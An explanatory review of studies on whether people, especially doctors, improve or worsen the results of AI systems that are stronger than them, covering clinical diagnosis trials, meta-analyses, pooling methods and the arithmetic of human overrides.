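| 70 US doctors, guided GPT-4 | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Eye specialists: residents, AMIE | 90% | 89% | 83% |
| Eye specialists: fellows, AMIE | 78% | 86% | 83% |
| Eye specialists: consultants, AMIE | 83% | 87% | 83% |

The last three rows come from *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), in which doctors gave a diagnosis before and after reading AMIE's response. Fellows, who are training in a subspecialty, and consultants both scored higher after reading it than they had before, and higher than AMIE. This is complementarity, but the margins over AMIE are only three and four points, well within the statistical uncertainty, and AMIE was roughly as good as these doctors were on their own. The residents began well ahead of AMIE and did not improve after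 reading its response.

### What doctors do with the advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors in dermatology answered questions, then saw answers and sources from an AI system called CORA and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

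The doctors in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also left many of their errors uncorrected. After seeing an AI's advice, individual doctors corrected between 35% and 47% of the diagnoses they had first got wrong. Some of the remaining errors may have persisted because the AI also missed the right diagnosis.

Assistance can also make errors harder to notice. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a trial that randomised 84 doctors to use either the internet alone or the internet plus RaDaR, an AI for rare diseases. Doctors with RaDaR diagnosed more accurately, getting about 49% right, but when they were wrong, they were more often highly confident. A doctor who feels sure has less reason to order another test or ask a colleague.

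An AI can also rely too heavily on the doctor's opinion, which makes it less useful for catching the doctor's mistakes. Everett and colleagues instructed their customised GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view, then checked a sample of cases to see whether it did. When the doctor had answered first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses only 3% of the time.

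### Pooling diagnoses without a conversation

The best evidence that doctors can improve on a stronger AI comes from a study in which they never saw its answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used a computer to combine diagnoses that doctors and AI had made separately. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin led the study, which drew on 40,762 diagnoses by doctors, covering 2,133 cases, from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on written cases.

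The researchers gave the same cases to five AI models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses. Software matched each free-text answer to an entry in a standard medical dictionary, so two names for one disease counted as the same answer.

The pooling worked like a weighted vote. Each model had a weight based on its accuracy on a separate set of cases, and all the doctors shared one weight. A diagnosis received the full weight of a participant who ranked it first, half the weight of one who ranked it second, a third for third place, and so on. The diagnosis with the highest total became the pool's first choice.

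Suppose an AI's ranking has a weight of 6 and a doctor's has a weight of 4, and that a first choice scores the full weight and a second choice scores half. The AI ranks pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while the doctor ranks the clot first and heart failure second. Pneumonia scores 6, heart failure scores 2, and the clot scores 3 + 4 = 7. The clot comes first in the combined ranking, even though the AI, which is more accurate than the doctor, ranked pneumonia first.

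This helps because correct answers tend to match more often than wrong ones. There are tens of thousands of disorders to choose from, and a doctor and an AI that are both wrong usually make different errors. The AI models agreed with one another more than they agreed with doctors, especially when they were wrong. A doctor's list was therefore a more independent check on an AI than a second AI's list.

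Four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor. Adding one doctor's diagnoses still improved every model's results, and adding more doctors improved them further. Groups that combined several doctors and AI models beat groups of only doctors or only AI models. Doctors therefore complemented even the stronger models, on a much larger set of cases than any of the trials used.

The pool avoided the problem that held back the doctors in those trials, because nobody had to decide whether to trust the AI. It set the weights from measured accuracy, and a first impression couldn't bias how it combined the answers. But in practice, a doctor would normally receive the pooled answer as advice and could override it. Zöller and colleagues list this as a question for future experiments.

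#### Would stronger models still gain?

Zöller and colleagues used five models from 2023 and early 2024. The best model gained least from adding doctors, and the worst gained most. Even the best model left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases. Individual doctors listed it in about 30% of those, so a doctor listed a correct diagnosis that the AI had missed in about one case in ten overall.

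That share limits how often a doctor can supply a diagnosis the AI has missed. If a newer model missed only 10% of cases and doctors still caught 30% of its misses, a doctor could add the missing diagnosis in 3% of cases. The figure could be lower, because the cases a better model still misses may also be the ones doctors find hardest.

The weights also limit the doctor's influence. With one doctor and one AI, the doctor can lift the AI's second choice above its first only if the doctor's weight is more than half the AI's. If the AI's weight in the example were 8 and the doctor's were 2, pneumonia would score 8 and the clot 4 + 2 = 6, so the pooled diagnosis would be the AI's. Several doctors who agreed could still outvote the AI, but their time costs more than one doctor's.

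The gain may therefore shrink without disappearing. Xu and colleagues found a tiny gain from combining human and AI answers, which also suggests this, though their participants weren't doctors. Zöller and colleagues also warn that the platform's editors may have left out the simplest and the rarest cases, and that the improvement they measured is probably an upper limit on what clinics would see.

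### When the patient has to describe the case

In most of these studies, the AI received a tidy account of the patient written by a professional, whereas members of the public have to supply the account themselves. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. Participants used one of three chatbots or, in the control group, any source they liked.

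The AI models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance, 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time.

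Participants often left out details the models needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations, well below their score when given the full scenarios. Participants then often left the right suggestion out of their final answer, perhaps because it came with several others and they had no way to rank them.

A score for AI alone therefore also reflects the work of whoever prepared the case. A patient at home has nobody to do that. Bean and colleagues' participants imagined the illness from a written scenario, so they couldn't check details against their own symptoms as a real patient could. But a real patient may also be frightened or in pain.

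The result is a strong argument against judging a medical chatbot by its exam scores, but a weaker one for needing a doctor in the conversation, because a system could ask better questions and explain its conclusions more clearly. Google built AMIE to take a patient's history in this way.

### From written cases to patients

Goh and colleagues warned that their result doesn't justify letting AI diagnose without a doctor. In the study's cases, clinicians had already interviewed and examined the patients and selected the relevant facts. Later studies have tested how much of the AI's lead depends on this work by clinicians.

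#### Do the test cases flatter the AI?

The AI in the Google test may have been trained on some of the 302 journal cases and their answers, but this can't explain GPT-4's score on unpublished cases. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues checked for this problem in o1-preview by comparing its results on journal cases from before and after the end of its training data. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the older cases and 73.5% of the newer ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

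It matters more which doctors the AI is compared with. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI* pooled 83 studies, in which GPT-4 was the most common model. AI performed about as well as non-expert doctors but was 15.8 percentage points less accurate than experts. Most of the studies had a high risk of bias and the models are now old, but the results still suggest that, on specialist cases, it is easier for AI to outperform generalists than specialists.

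Scoring lists of diagnoses can also favour an AI that offers many possibilities, because the true diagnosis may be on the list even if neither the AI nor a reader could pick it out.

#### Real emergency patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested o1, the full version of o1-preview, on 79 randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and two attending physicians each gave a second opinion at three points in each patient's stay. Two other physicians scored the answers and could rarely tell which ones came from the model.

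At triage, when the least information was available, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for the two physicians. By admission to a ward or intensive care, the figures were 79.7% for o1 and 75.9% and 68.4% for the physicians. o1's lead over the better physician shrank from about 11 percentage points to about 4 as more information became available.

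The study appeared in *Science* in spring 2026. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports the published version's emergency-room figures as 67% for the AI and 55% for physicians. Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) shows that the study's title no longer included the word "superhuman".

Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) that the AI "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". That addresses the complaint that AI succeeds only on tidy, selected cases, but not the complaint about gathering information, because nurses and doctors had questioned and examined these patients and written the notes that o1 read. The two physicians also worked from records, so they had no bedside impressions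 of their own to use.

Emergency medicine also involves more than diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency decisions often centre on who needs care first, where to send them and what to do immediately. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Narang says the results don't suggest AI is ready to practise medicine.

#### AI that gathers the history itself

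Later systems can work towards a diagnosis step by step instead of starting from a finished case. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes one that was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, in a study that *Science* published in October 2026. The tool diagnosed 83% of the cases in a simulation, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). These figures compare the tool with doctors, so they don't show what a doctor could add to it.

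AMIE has held whole consultations by text with actors playing patients. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), it matched or surpassed primary care doctors in every specialty tested. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), where AMIE and the doctors also had to interpret medical images and other material, AMIE was again more accurate. However, the actors had learned consistent stories that contained the facts needed for the diagnosis.

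*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients in 2025. AMIE interviewed 100 patients of a Boston primary care clinic by chat, up to five days before an urgent appointment. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one, but in one case corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming.

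Eight weeks later, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's output used the medical records to establish each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE had listed the right diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients who also attended their appointment. It had ranked that diagnosis first for 55 of the 98, a little over half.

Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinic's own doctors, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. The doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

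The clinic's doctors received AMIE's transcript, summary and list of possible diagnoses before the appointment, though in 27% of the surveys they returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to read this material. They could also question and examine the patient. The study therefore roughly compared an AI that had only a chat with the patient to a doctor who had an appointment and, usually, the AI's advice as well.

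The raters could detect no improvement in diagnosis from everything the doctor added. But they compared lists for only 98 patients, and the researchers had shortened the lists to equal length, so the study could have missed a modest gain. The study also had no group of patients whose doctors worked without AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE helped the doctors.

AMIE's 90% is less certain than it looks because, for 52 of the 98 patients, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement with no confirming test. Many of these patients had minor complaints that went away by themselves. The doctor might have read AMIE's list first, so AMIE could have influenced the diagnosis it was later marked against. Its accuracy was high in both groups, but somewhat higher for the 52 than for the 46 patients with a confirming test.

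The patients were also a favourable sample. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. Participants had to have a computer or similar device and speak English as their main language. They tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent patients. Two people had to leave the study during the chat because they wanted to discuss an excluded subject rather than the problem in their booking.

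#### Which objections hold

An AI can now take a history from patients like these when their complaints are simple. AMIE did it well enough to produce useful lists of possible diagnoses, and because it asked the questions itself, it avoided much of the loss that Bean and colleagues found. Its performance with confused, very ill or reluctant patients is still unknown.

The objection about physical examination is valid. An AI in a chat can't feel an abdomen or listen to a chest, so a doctor or nurse must examine the patient and provide the findings. But contributing this information doesn't settle whether the same person should then overrule the AI's diagnosis.

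Doctors may also keep contributing knowledge of what is practical. The clinic's doctors knew how their clinic worked and what follow-up they could arrange, which may be why raters preferred their plans on practicality and cost. An AI with the same information might close that gap, but no trial has tested this. None of these studies randomly assigned real patients to diagnosis by AI alone or by a doctor with AI, the comparison that would show whether the doctor still improves the result.

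## What do experiments show when the AI is the stronger partner?

Doctors working with an AI that diagnosed better than they did usually scored higher than they did alone but lower than the AI did alone. Experiments in many other kinds of work show the same pattern.

In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments that scored people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many tested several set-ups, which gave 370 comparisons. To put accuracy, error rates and quality ratings on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, or typical spread.

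| Team compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, all experiments | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better partner, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better partner, where the person was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Better partner, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Better partner, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Better partner, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

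On average there was augmentation but no complementarity, though results differed sharply depending on which partner was stronger. When the person was stronger, the team beat both partners. When the AI was stronger, the team beat the person by 0.74 but fell 0.54 short of the AI, closing a little more than half the gap between them. These people gained a lot from the AI, but on average they would have gained more by copying it.

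When the person was stronger than the AI, the team often did better than the person alone, which would be impossible if teams simply averaged their members' abilities.

In more than 95% of these systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The average effect of −0.54 therefore describes this arrangement, and other ways of combining people and AI could do better. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Publication bias probably doesn't explain the losses, because journals would be more likely to publish studies in which teams succeed.

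Most of the AI in that review was not generative. Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar average shortfall in their 2026 analysis, which covers only generative AI and has almost no papers in common with the earlier review. They estimated the shortfall at 0.35 across 54 experiments, or 0.20 without eight outliers.

### Knowing when to trust yourself

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that better performers are also better at judging when to trust themselves, which would explain this split. In their example, the human-AI team scored four points below the AI alone on fake hotel reviews but beat both partners on bird images.

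The original experiment, reported in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera et al., 2023), complicates this explanation. The researchers recruited 225 people online and had each judge 30 items. The AI was a mock-up with fixed accuracy. It got 19 of the 20 ordinary items right but only 3 of the 10 from two difficult groups, or 22 of 30 overall. The researchers told participants that it was 90% accurate. Some participants saw only its answers, while others also saw a warning on each difficult item that gave the AI's accuracy on items of that kind.

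On birds, people and the AI together did better than either alone only when people had these warnings. One difficult group contained two similar species of woodpecker, which the AI identified correctly one time in five. People who saw its answers without a warning did significantly worse on these birds than people who had no AI. They accepted the AI's wrong answers even though they were better than the AI at this task overall.

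On hotel reviews, the warnings didn't make people more accurate on the difficult items. But a review is either real or fake, so anyone who knows the AI is usually wrong about a certain kind of review can reverse its answer, even with no skill at spotting fakes. Reversing the AI's answers for both difficult groups and accepting the rest would have given 26 correct answers out of 30, or 87%. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

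The experiment also had a third task, classifying satellite images. People were much better at it than the AI, scoring about 90% alone, but this wasn't enough for complementarity. They had little left to gain from the AI, and it made no significant difference to their scores.

The hypothesis may still be right, but this experiment can't confirm it. The three tasks differed in many ways besides whether the human or the AI was stronger, including the number of possible answers and whether a warning included instructions on what to do.

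### Would feedback help?

One response to these results is that the participants never had a fair chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. A typical study had one session of about 30 judgements with no practice, and only ten papers told participants whether their answers were correct.

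Teams tended to beat the better partner when people had both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers (g = +0.30), but did worse than the better partner when people had explanations without feedback (g = −0.31). Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. Without feedback, a fluent explanation of a wrong answer may make that answer more convincing.

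This is a correlation across studies. None of the 74 papers randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Researchers who provided feedback may also have chosen different tasks, recruited more motivated people or used an AI that was weaker relative to them, and any of these could have produced the difference. Berger and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics in the original review one at a time, and the direction of the result didn't change. But with only ten papers, they couldn't rule out that a combination of these characteristics, or a characteristic nobody had recorded, explained the difference.

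The estimate for feedback with explanations is also imprecise, with 24 comparisons and a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.48. The evidence that explanations without feedback are associated with losses is stronger, with 148 comparisons and an interval entirely below zero.

Even if feedback helps, it may only teach people to defer. In the three studies for which they had judgement-by-judgement data, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to agree with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. Deferring to a stronger AI can bring a team up to the AI's level. To do better, people must also learn when not to defer, and at work they may find out the right answer late or never. According to idw's press release about the study, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), nobody yet knows whether the findings apply to generative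 AI.

The AI can also make its own mistakes easier to spot. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), participants worked with AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. When that chance was ten percentage points higher, the team's score relative to the better partner was about two points higher.

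### Using a person's answer without giving them the last word

In all these experiments, the person had to decide how much weight to give the AI. A formula can set that weight instead, as it did when Zöller and colleagues pooled diagnoses. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues developed a method that also accounts for how sure each partner is, described in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024).

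Their harder test used BrainBench, a set of neuroscience abstracts that each come in two versions, one real and one with altered results. Neuroscience experts picked the version they thought was real and rated their confidence. Three sizes of Llama 2, a language model Meta released in 2023, chose between the same versions. The researchers measured a model's confidence by how much more predictable one version was to the model than the other. All three models were more accurate than the experts.

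The method uses past cases with known answers to give each partner a weight. It multiplies each partner's confidence by that weight and adds the result to the score of the answer they chose. Suppose a model has a weight of 2 and an expert has a weight of 1. The model picks version A with a confidence of 0.2, which scores 0.4. The expert picks version B with a confidence of 0.7, which scores 0.7, so the team answers B. If the model's confidence had been 0.5, version A would have scored 1.0 and won. When the partners disagree, the team gives the weaker partner's answer only if that partner is fairly confident and the stronger one isn't.

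Adding an expert improved every team of one, two or three models. When the researchers ignored confidence and used only the weights, adding an expert no longer helped reliably. This makes sense for a pair choosing between two answers, because the partner with the larger weight would decide every disagreement. In an easier test, people and older image-recognition systems labelled distorted photographs, and adding a person helped whether or not the researchers used confidence ratings.

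Yáñez and colleagues say that for a human-AI team to succeed, the partners must be more accurate when they are more confident and must make mistakes on different cases. The researchers avoided the best models on BrainBench and used the test cases with the smaller gap between models and experts, because a vastly superior partner might leave people nothing to add. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior announced the paper's publication in *Patterns* in 2025 under the title *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*. That title is too sweeping, because the result applies to AI that is moderately better than people.

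Tests with newer models have been less encouraging. Xu and colleagues used confidence to choose between human answers and those of GPT-5-mini, which was much more accurate, and gained only 0.4 points. This was partly because their methods chose the AI's answer at least 93% of the time. On questions about detecting deception, confidence was no better than chance at identifying the right answers, so Yáñez and colleagues' first condition was not met.

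The people and models in Shi and colleagues' study were about equally accurate overall, which should have made combining them easier. The researchers tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human-AI pairings. Even when they picked the best-performing selection rule for each combination afterwards, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better partner. Neither study used experts in the subject, and both used rules that chose one answer or the other instead of adding up weighted votes. The results still show that replacing human judgement with a formula doesn't guarantee a gain.

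One clear advantage of a formula over giving a person the final say is that the person can answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. In Shi and colleagues' study, groups of three people working without AI were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 20.6% for groups that saw three candidate answers from Sonnet. The groups that saw Sonnet's answers did better on the questions it got right, so overall accuracy was about the same. But a team gains nothing when people correctly answer questions the AI already gets right. The researchers caution that this comparison doesn't prove that the suggestions caused the difference.

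An organisation can therefore use a person's information without giving that person the last word. An insurer could ask an assessor for a ruling and a confidence rating, then combine these with the AI's answer using a rule tested on past claims. The assessor's input might improve the final rulings even if letting the assessor override the AI would make them worse. The insurer would still have to pay for a human judgement on every claim, and it would need enough settled claims to work out how much weight to give the assessor and the AI.

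### Giving the same people a stronger AI

Most of this evidence comes from comparing experiments that used different tasks and different AIs. Experiments where the AI was stronger may also have had harder questions or less capable participants, so they don't show directly what happens when the AI improves. A few newer experiments change the AI and keep the task the same.

In *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), people answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning by chatting with an AI. Some used GPT-4o and others used Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model from Meta. Working alone, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama. When people worked with the models, the gap was nine points if they went straight to the AI and five if they first tried the question themselves.

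People helped the weaker model, Llama, more often than the stronger one, GPT-4o. Teams with Llama did better than the model alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%. Teams with GPT-4o did better than the model alone on 15% and worse on 57%. On maths, people with GPT-4o did significantly better than people alone but significantly worse than GPT-4o alone.

Users overriding correct AI answers explains only part of this loss. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly by itself but users working with it got wrong. The model had given the user the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the others it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the user had left out a crucial detail or asked a slightly different question. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study had the same trouble when they described medical symptoms to a chatbot.

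#### A dispute over the same data

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed the ChatBench data and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They found that people alone scored 55.5%, GPT-4o alone scored 71%, and people working with GPT-4o scored higher than either.

The disagreement seems to come from how each analysis measured the AI alone. Chang and colleagues' preferred free-text test let the model write out its reasoning before answering, as it would for a user. They also ran tests that allowed only a single-letter answer, which predicted the model's performance with users much less well. The two models are 32 points apart in Riedl and Weidmann's figures, compared with 25 in the free-text test, so Riedl and Weidmann appear to use a different baseline. If that baseline didn't let GPT-4o work through the maths problems, some of the apparent complementarity comes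 from letting it reason. The free-text comparison is fairer, because anyone who replaced the team with the AI would let it reason.

Riedl and Weidmann have stronger evidence from cases in which the person and the AI were each likely to be wrong alone. They estimate from a model that pairs were 4.6 points more accurate on these cases than someone who always deferred to whichever partner was likelier to be right. Choosing between two wrong answers can't produce a right one, but a conversation can, because the user may explain the problem differently, or spot a faulty step and ask the AI to try again.

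They found no such benefit in an older dataset in which 1,621 people received the AI's answer and an explanation but couldn't reply. There, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. Conversation may therefore be a source of complementarity that most of the experiments in the 2024 review couldn't detect. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the models of late 2026 leave users far fewer wrong answers to correct on questions of this kind.

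Riedl and Weidmann also estimated each person's ability to answer questions alone and with AI. The two abilities were only moderately correlated (0.34, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This is some evidence against the idea that being good at a task makes people good at using AI for it, although Vaccaro and colleagues' hypothesis is more about differences between tasks than between people.

#### Thirteen models

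*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) covers the widest range of AI strength. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, either unaided or with one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the work out of seven. Merali also had the AI do some of the tasks alone. These tasks involved analysis and writing and didn't require outside software.

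On these tasks, people without AI averaged 3.5. The weakest models scored between 3.3 and 3.7 alone, and people using them scored about 4.3, which is clear complementarity. The strongest models scored between 5 and 6 alone, but people using them also scored about 4.3. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the AI raised its own grade by half a point but didn't raise the grade of people using it.

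Participants had good reason to hand in better work, because a grade of five or more raised their pay from $15 to $30. Many of those with the strongest models could probably have earned the bonus by submitting the AI's work unchanged. Merali suggests that people settle for a fixed standard, or rewrite the AI's work until it is closer to their own. Each year of progress in the models did, however, cut the time per task by about 8%.

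Only a few dozen people used each model, so the flat trend is uncertain. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so some of the loss may have happened before the AI produced anything, as in ChatBench. Even so, the fall from nearly six to 4.3 is large. This is the most direct evidence that, on the same task, people can go from improving an AI's work to making it worse as the AI gets stronger.

### Creative work

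In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found the most hopeful results in creation tasks. They suggested that a person can supply the idea for a picture or a document while the AI fills in the routine parts. But the average gain in these tasks came from only 34 comparisons and could have been due to chance.

Merali's results suggest that this advantage may not last, at least for business reports. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis also found that, working alone, people and generative AI performed about equally well on creation tasks, while the AI was clearly better on decision tasks. Teams may have done better at creative work partly because the AI wasn't yet the stronger partner. Neither source shows conclusively what happens in fiction or art, where people may disagree about what counts as better.

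How the partners divide a task may matter more than whether the task is creative. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better relative to the stronger partner when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is another correlation across studies, and the 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned parts to each partner in advance. The result is plausible, though, because a person who handles only the parts they do better has fewer chances to spoil the AI's work.

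## Why would the human contribution shrink as the AI improves?

In Merali's experiment, stronger models did better work on their own, but the people using them did no better than people using weaker models. When an AI is more accurate, a person reviewing its answers has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to change to wrong ones. A reviewer who improves a weaker AI's results can therefore make a stronger AI's results worse, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same.

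### The arithmetic of overrides

Let a be the AI's accuracy. The person's *correction rate*, c, is the share of the AI's wrong answers that they put right. Their *spoiling rate*, d, is the share of its right answers that they change to wrong ones. The AI is wrong in 1 − a of all cases, so corrections add (1 − a)c to its accuracy. It is right in the rest, so bad overrides take away ad:

Team accuracy = a + (1 − a)c − ad

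Here a is the probability that the AI is right, c is the probability that the person corrects a wrong answer, and d is the probability that the person spoils a right one. The person helps only if (1 − a)c is greater than ad, which means that c/d must be greater than a/(1 − a), the odds that the AI is right. If the AI is 80% accurate, those odds are 4 to 1, so the person must be more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 99% accuracy, the odds are 99 to 1. The break-even accuracy is c/(c + d), above which the person's overrides make the results worse.

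Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors and spoils only 2% of its right answers. In 1,000 cases, this happens:

| AI's accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Team accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 16 | 88.4% | +8.4 points |
| 95% | 25 | 19 | 95.6% | +0.6 points |
| 99% | 5 | 20 | 97.5% | −1.5 points |

The reviewer stops helping once the AI's accuracy reaches 0.5/0.52, or about 96.2%. The team's accuracy still rises with the AI's, but it can't exceed 98% because the reviewer spoils 2% of the right answers. With the 99% accurate AI, a reviewer who corrects half the errors helps only if they spoil fewer than about one right answer in 200.

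The insurance assessor from earlier corrected four of the AI's 15 wrong rulings but changed nine of its 85 right ones to wrong. At those rates, the assessor's corrections and new errors would balance if the AI were right about 72% of the time. The AI was right 85% of the time, well above that point, so the assessor's changes lowered accuracy overall.

Experts in *EduPanel* (2026) did better than the assessor. They checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors, but they also disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. If they had overridden every rating they disagreed with, and corrected every error they caught, they would have fixed as many ratings as they spoiled when the AI was about 81% accurate. This estimate favors the experts, because someone who notices an error may still replace it with another wrong rating.

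### When the two rates change

The correction and spoiling rates will probably change as the AI improves. A better AI probably stops making the obvious mistakes, which would leave the reviewer with harder ones to find. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 55% of the planted errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those two points off. Smaller errors usually matter less, though, so a falling correction rate can overstate how much the human contribution shrinks.

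Rare errors are also easier to miss. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it affects even trained radiologists and airport screeners. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets in a visual search when targets appear in 10% of cases or fewer. One group of researchers tried seven remedies, and the only one that worked, mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also caused more false alarms. For a person reviewing an AI's output, that would mean a higher correction rate but also a higher spoiling rate.

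Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*. Participants looked for a perfect letter T among ten similar shapes, while a mock AI drew a box around the shape it had supposedly identified. The researchers set how often the AI was correct. In a third of its errors, the AI boxed the wrong shape in an image that contained a T, so it was right about whether there was a T more often than about where it was.

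| AI's output fully correct | AI right about whether there is a T | People with the AI | Gain over the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 87% | 20 points |
| 70% | 80% | 91% | 11 points |
| 80% | 87% | 93% | 6 points |
| 90% | 93% | 96% | 3 points |
| 95% | 97% | 97% | about 0 |

Most of this decline comes from the AI leaving fewer errors to correct. People also showed some sign of complacency. When the AI boxed a wrong letter in an image with no T, they only had to look inside the box to see the mistake, yet they caught it less reliably with the 95% AI than with the 50% one. But each person using the 95% AI saw only two such errors, and three later experiments, with accuracies from 70% to 90%, found no consistent effect. So the evidence that rarity alone lowers the correction rate is stronger for search tasks in general than for checking an AI.

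Checking an AI's work also takes effort, and a better AI gives people less reason to make that effort. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study that hired 181 professional recruiters to review résumés, models this and finds that a better algorithm can produce a worse combined result. Checking that catches half of the AI's errors without introducing new ones adds ten percentage points of accuracy when the AI is 80% accurate, but only half a point when it is 99% accurate. An employer who pays for each point gained would have to pay 20 times as much per point to make the same checking worthwhile. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that reaches a similar conclusion about the cost of keeping reviewers vigilant.

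People may also learn to defer, which lowers the spoiling rate but usually lowers the correction rate too. The break-even point depends only on the ratio between the two. Suppose the reviewer in the first table becomes much more cautious when the AI reaches 99% accuracy, correcting 20% of its errors and spoiling 0.2% of its right answers. The ratio rises from 25 to 100, which is just enough for the reviewer to improve on the AI alone. In 100,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 200 errors and spoils 198 right answers. Even a reviewer who never made a bad override could add at most one percentage point to this AI's accuracy.

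In Shi and colleagues' data, groups that saw candidate answers from Sonnet corrected fewer of its errors than unaided groups did, but they also spoiled fewer of its right answers, about 16% compared with 23.7%. Replacing Sonnet's answers with the unaided groups' votes would leave accuracy unchanged if Sonnet were right 61% of the time, but would lower it at Sonnet's actual accuracy of 65.3%. For the groups that saw its answers, this break-even point was lower, at 56%.

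A second kind of help did better. Google's Gemini split each question into parts, suggested answers to the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Compared with unaided groups, the correction rate again fell sharply, from 36.2% to 21.8%, but the spoiling rate halved, from 22% to about 11%. This raised the break-even accuracy from 62% to 67%, and the groups scored 64.5%, about a point above Gemini alone. A one-point lead is weak evidence of complementarity, and since each kind of help used a different model, the difference between them may be due to the models. But the result shows that people can correct fewer errors and still be more useful if they spoil far fewer right answers.

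### Shared evidence and double counting

The override formula doesn't explain why people change right answers to wrong ones. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Saurabh Amin and colleagues, starts from one mistake that people make when using advice and works out its consequences as the AI improves.

In the model, a person and an AI both estimate an unknown number, such as the fair value of an insurance claim. There are many small clues to this number, all independent and equally reliable. The person averages the clues they have, which are their private information, and the AI averages its own set. More clues give a more precise estimate, so a more capable AI is one that draws on more clues.

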